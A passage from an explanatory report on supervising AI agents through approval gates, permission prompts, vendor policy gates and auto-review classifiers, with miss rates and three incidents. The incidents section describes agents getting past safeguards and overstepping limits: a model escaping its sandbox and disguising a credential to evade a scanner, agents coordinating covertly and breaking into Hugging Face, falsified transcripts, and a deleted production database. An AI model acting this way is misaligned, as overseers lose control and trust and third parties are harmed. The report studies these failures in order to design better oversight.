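The disagreement rates look small partly because they include the cases that people still reviewed. Among the reviews it avoided, the system with reuse and rules disagreed with the human decision in about 1% of code changes, 42% of translations and 38% of writing suggestions.

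For code changes, nearly all the savings came from a rule that skipped review for changes to documentation. The rule for translations skipped review for short, low-risk passages that passed automatic checks. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but editors had changed the text in about 63% of those cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the translation rule unsafe, though they could use the ledger to trace the extra disagreements to this one rule.

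Some disagreements may not be errors, since an editor may have changed a correct translation for style, and most remain unclassified. The reuse figures are also optimistic. The traces contain no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the figures measure how often cases recur, not how often the full test would have allowed reuse. Exact matching would probably save little work for refunds, which differ in order, amount and complaint.

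The system also reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 traces with a recorded artifact, which confirms that it can reconstruct what it stored. The study didn't compare guarded commits with any live approval pipeline, and no agent in it tried to get around the adapter. The study therefore supports the claim that developers can build such records from existing data, but not the claim that the design prevents more bad actions than companies' current approval systems.

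### How carefully people review

Even a perfect record of an approval is of little use if the clerk didn't read the request. Most published data on this comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless and correctly approved, so neither figure proves that people are careless.

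To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

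Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the conditions favoured careless approval. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A clerk who approves real payments could do much better. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a permission prompt is a dependable gate.

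In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't ensure close review. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

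Poor approval prompts are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and filesystems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever code that file contains. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

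### Fewer approvals with more information

If attention declines with every prompt, the orchestrator should request approval less often and only for decisions that matter. Anthropic's figures give this some support. The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read the request when the decision matters. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

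*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and ask for additional confirmation if it can't. A refund clerk would need the order's price, earlier refunds, the source of the card number, the relevant policy and any change since the last review.

Asking less often has a cost, because some harmful requests never reach a person. Suppose a share s of them still does. If reviewers catch a share q₁ when they answer every prompt and q₂ when they answer only the selected ones, fewer prompts catch more harm only if

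s × q₂ > q₁.

With Anthropic's figures of 5% for q₁ and 17% for q₂, the selection would have to send at least 29% of the harmful requests to a human. That is an easy target, but even if the selection sent all of them, 83% of the harm would go uncaught. So prompts have to improve as well as become rarer, or other gates have to catch the rest.

The best counter-evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action, one relied on an automatic reviewer, and one set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using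 them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action.

Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Their total time was also not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

This is a good reason not to assume that fewer prompts make people more careful. The study didn't test fatigue, because 18 prompts are far fewer than a developer may face in a day. It also didn't give the group with rules better information in exchange for fewer questions. The figures imply that the people who approved every action blocked around 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but one difference is that Yan's participants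 judged a short list of everyday actions, while Anthropic's judged shell commands in the middle of other work.

Automatic reviewers can replace some of these approvals, but they can misjudge what a user has consented to. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as approval for the action. This is the same error as in the $180 refund example, but made by a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

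The shop's automatic branch already handles most refunds, so the clerk reviews 20 a day instead of 100. At three minutes each, that takes one hour instead of five. The shop could use Anthropic's method to measure the clerk's attention, by occasionally adding a test request that the clerk should refuse and making sure no money is paid if the clerk approves it.

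## What deployed systems and incidents show

Companies can also buy a gate instead of building one. By late 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered products that check an agent's tool calls against the customer's policy. Their documentation describes how these checks should work, but not how many harmful actions they stop. The available evidence on that comes from incidents and from some figures that developers of coding agents have published.

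### Policy gates from three providers

AWS places its gate at AgentCore Gateway, a service between the agent and its remote tools. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control. Once a developer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

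AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. The stated requirement is that only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to $500. The rule requires `amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. A fixed rule gives the same decision every time, but it can still be written incorrectly.

This is an action-local check. AWS describes the controls as based on the user's identity and the tool's parameters, which aren't enough to enforce the daily limit or to establish that the agent identified the customer first. A developer can add history through an interceptor, custom code that runs before or after each tool call. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes using interceptors together with Policy. For refunds, the interceptor could reserve the amount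 in the ledger. A verdict can also depend partly on a model. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a rule compares a classifier's score between 0 and 1 with a threshold.

AWS Step Functions enforces the order of steps in a fixed workflow. AWS advises developers to validate each agent task's input inside the workflow definition and to log every transition. It also recommends circuit breakers, which stop retrying a step that keeps failing and send the run to a quarantine path for investigation.

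Google's Agent Gateway acts earlier, intercepting a model's reply that proposes a tool call before the agent's program receives it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a policy engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the company's rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message and a reason, so the orchestrator has no call to dispatch. Companies write rules, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75, in plain English, and a language model interprets them each time.

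That model also receives the conversation history, so the gate can apply some cross-step policies. One of Google's example policies allows shipping requests only for addresses already validated. But the verdict still depends on how a model interprets the transcript, and the transcript of one chat doesn't include a refund paid in another. The check on user intent also has limited value for a refund agent, because the user is the customer. It can catch an instruction that a third party planted in an email, but when a dishonest customer asks for an undeserved refund, the refund matches the user's intent.

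Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs in the middleware of its Agent Framework, where developers can insert code at each stage of a run. Microsoft (2026) states that the toolkit checks every tool call, resource access and message between agents, and that each check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The toolkit also integrates with another agent framework, Strands Agents, whose documentation page *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes fixed rules that use no model judgement and return one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or steer the agent with guidance.

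It is less clear whether Microsoft's rules can take earlier steps into account. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the policy engine as stateless, meaning it keeps no information between calls, but PolicyLayer sells a competing product. Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, a format for portable files that define where, when and how policies apply throughout an agent's run. Microsoft presents it as a remedy for enforcement scattered across prompts, application code and classifiers. FIDES, a separate feature, tracks where data came from.

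| Provider | Where the gate sits | What decides | Use of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Between the agent and its remote tools | Fixed rules, optionally with a classifier's score | Only through custom code, as far as the documented rules show |
| Google | On the model's reply, before the agent's program receives it | A language model | Yes, from the conversation history |
| Microsoft | Inside the agent's program | Fixed rules | Unclear; a competitor calls the engine stateless |

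All three leave complete mediation to the customer. AWS's policy applies only to tool traffic that customers route through the gateway, so a tool with another network path avoids it. Google's product requires an administrator to match the request path of every model interface the agents use. If a team adds a model from a new provider and nobody updates the setting, the engine presumably never receives that model's proposed calls. Microsoft's toolkit needs no separate proxy, which keeps it fast but exposes it to Kaptein and colleagues' objection to checks inside the agent's own process.

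For the refund workflow, a fixed rule is better for checking amounts, because comparing $89 with $75 doesn't require a language model. Google's approach is more useful for a rule such as "the complaint must describe a fault that the returns policy covers". The daily limit needs a shared ledger under any of the three approaches.

### Blocks and false alarms in coding agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed count of what a deployed gate does. Its coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. In Auto-review mode, a second model approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox, which would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

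| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The reviewer interrupted the user three times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't record how many of the seven denied actions were harmful. In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer refused 0.9%. At that rate it would refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if all were harmless, so the seven denials could all be false alarms. However, users may have been wrong to approve some of the requests in that sample.

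Trębacz and colleagues measured misses using mostly synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases in three attack categories, and 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included. They explain that it mostly allowed the remaining cases because the damage wasn't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. People and AI systems testing the reviewer also misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a security guarantee.

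OpenAI also states that the reviewer is designed not to run for routine actions already allowed inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the snapshot. If an agent overwrites the wrong file in a folder where it's allowed to write, the reviewer doesn't check that action.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works similarly, using a two-stage classifier. According to gu-log (2026), which relays Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full classifier wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the second stage also increased misses, from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

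In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's engineering team reports that about 10% of its session transcripts contained a denial. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of harmless calls, and its errors were independent, about 10% of harmless 26-call sessions would also contain a denial. The team would have to review the denied actions to find out whether the denials were false alarms.

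Miss rates vary widely with the test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on four kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The testers varied how specific the user's request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the tier where the classifier decides, but the miss rate among those was still 70%, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17% on real cases. The exact rate is uncertain because a Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, and BestHub's account is second-hand. Still, the test suggests that 17% is a poor estimate for an agent with powerful tools and vague instructions.

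A prompt update can also abruptly change how a model-based gate behaves. Vaughan (2026), a personal blog that no other source here confirms, describes an update to Codex's reviewer prompt on 9 July 2026. The new prompt reportedly led the reviewer to flag ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft and routine password changes as credential harvesting. OpenAI restored the old prompt four days later. If the account is accurate, testing the new prompt on recorded harmless requests would probably have exposed the problem before release, because these actions are so common.

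### Three incidents

Incidents can show failures that a benchmark's designers may not have thought of. The useful questions for supervision at the orchestrator are whether the action passed through the orchestrator, whether checking that action alone would have been enough, what history a better check would have needed, and whether anyone could still have intervened.

| Incident | Did the action pass through the orchestrator? | Would an action-local check have caught it? | What history was needed? | Could anyone have stopped it? |
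|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted production database | Probably | Yes, if it recognised the deletion | None | Not once it had begun |
| Long-running model that evaded a credential scanner | Probably | No, the scanner was such a check and missed it | The earlier blocked attempt | Yes, between attempts |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Probably, one agent at a time | Some of the break-in, but not the coordination | The other agents' actions | Yes, for several weeks |

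The entries say "probably" because none of the accounts describes in full how the program running the agents dispatched each action.

### A deleted database

Chen and colleagues describe the first incident second-hand, from other reports. A coding agent in the editor Cursor was trying to fix a configuration error when it deleted a company's production database and all the backups within seconds. Its credential allowed far more than the task required, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The company recovered the data from an internal snapshot that the agent had no record of.

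An approval gate on deletions would have prevented this without any record of earlier steps, but only if it could identify the call as a deletion. That is easy if the agent has a tool named `delete_database` and harder if it sends a command or web request through a general-purpose tool. A credential that can't delete production data avoids this problem, because the database rejects the deletion whatever form the request takes.

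The speed of the deletion also limits what monitoring could have achieved. If the damage is complete in seconds, a person alerted after the first destructive call can only start the recovery. In the refund workflow, the equivalent mistake would be to give the agent an administrator's password for the payment service when it only needs permission to refund existing orders.

### A model that worked around its limits

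OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described problems with an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had let some employees use the model under monitoring, and paused access after it repeatedly got around restrictions.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. To prevent the disclosure, a gate would have had to act before the model published.

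In the other case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the request contained a credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

A check on one action at a time may pass each step of the second attempt. The history shows that these steps follow a refusal and pursue the same forbidden result. A fixed rule on an order's total is enough to catch a split refund, but OpenAI's model could disguise its next attempt in many ways, which is a reason to have another model judge the sequence.

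OpenAI built such a monitor, which reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and gave users a better view of the agent's actions.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. Unlike in the offline replays described earlier, the model chose its actions anew in each rerun, so it could respond to the new safeguards but might not attempt the same thing again. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all the misses were low-severity, but it doesn't give a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

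The low severity rating of these examples is debatable. In one, the model logged in to its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that failed only because it timed out, and that would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. These actions caused little harm, but a supervisor that misses them could also miss similar attempts that succeed.

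OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI relied on the same monitoring to detect circumvention. It also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the result doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

### Isolated agents that found one another

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test in a separate research environment, where OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards to measure their full ability. Its monitors of the models' written reasoning, which covered most internal use of coding agents, didn't run on this test either (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)).

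The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a server from which they could install software. They found they could leave messages there for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board and roughly 1,200 agents that used it. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

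Posting on the main board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so the posts would have looked like ordinary use of a permitted service to a gate on each agent's calls. Microsoft's check on messages between agents wouldn't necessarily help, because software can detect a message only if it travels through a known channel. FORGE's provenance guarantee depends on a complete record of messages, so it would fail for the same reason.

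Detecting the coordination would have required comparing the agents' traces, because one agent's trace contains the write to the server and another's contains the read of the same text. In the refund workflow, two agents with no messaging tool could communicate through the delivery notes on a customer's account. The orchestrator has to treat every place that one agent can write to and another can read from as a possible channel, or give each agent its own copy.

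The agents also accepted authorisation from one another. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was outside the task. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. An approval barrier would have rejected the message because the sender had no authority to approve anything.

Checks on individual actions could have caught parts of the break-in. OpenAI later ran its Auto-review system on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. In another preliminary experiment, with the production version of Codex and its system prompt, the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team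 more than a day before the breach. The company ran these tests itself, and it improved its monitors' recall for this behaviour with hindsight. The results support using the safeguards in internal tests but may overstate how well they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier opportunities:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
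|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an automatic alert, responders found that agents were using the server as a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the server offline and later rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents created a new message board |
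| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect it to the breach |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The June alert is especially important for supervision because the responders correctly identified the unsanctioned channel and still let the run continue. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the channel was.

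OpenAI has since changed its default so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face. It would not have saved the deleted database, because an irreversible action that takes seconds has to be held at a gate before it runs.

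Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models, and found one more active version on 29 July. An orchestrator that keeps an inventory of its running agents could make a shutdown faster and more complete.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it appear that they had run a different command. It describes all of this falsification as small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors rely on a record that the agents couldn't alter.

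METR's investigation is the best independent evidence on the incident, but it had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope, and the investigators didn't verify OpenAI's report.

### Incidents nobody counts

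Incident reports are a biased sample of how gates perform. Nobody publishes a report when a gate blocks an unauthorised refund, but there is a loss to investigate if the gate fails or doesn't exist. Suppose one shop's gate stops 99 of 100 unauthorised refunds, while another shop has no gate and an agent that attempts only one. Each shop has one incident to report, so we can't judge the gate by the number of incidents.

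The known incidents are also limited to those that became public. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI had linked its own agents to it, and the contest submission was public from the start. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour and has published a few examples, including deleted code branches and attempted changes to a production database, but these don't show how often agents misbehave. A $40 refund to the wrong customer might never appear in any log. The known cases therefore overrepresent dramatic failures, coding agents and companies that investigate their own systems.

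Counting denials alone doesn't correct the bias, as the seven denials at OpenAI show. A shop could learn more by having a clerk judge random samples of both denied and approved refunds without seeing the gate's verdict. The denied sample gives the share of denials that were justified, and the approved sample gives an estimate of how many approved refunds the gate should have denied. Serious errors may be too rare to appear in either sample, so the shop would still need to plant test cases for them.
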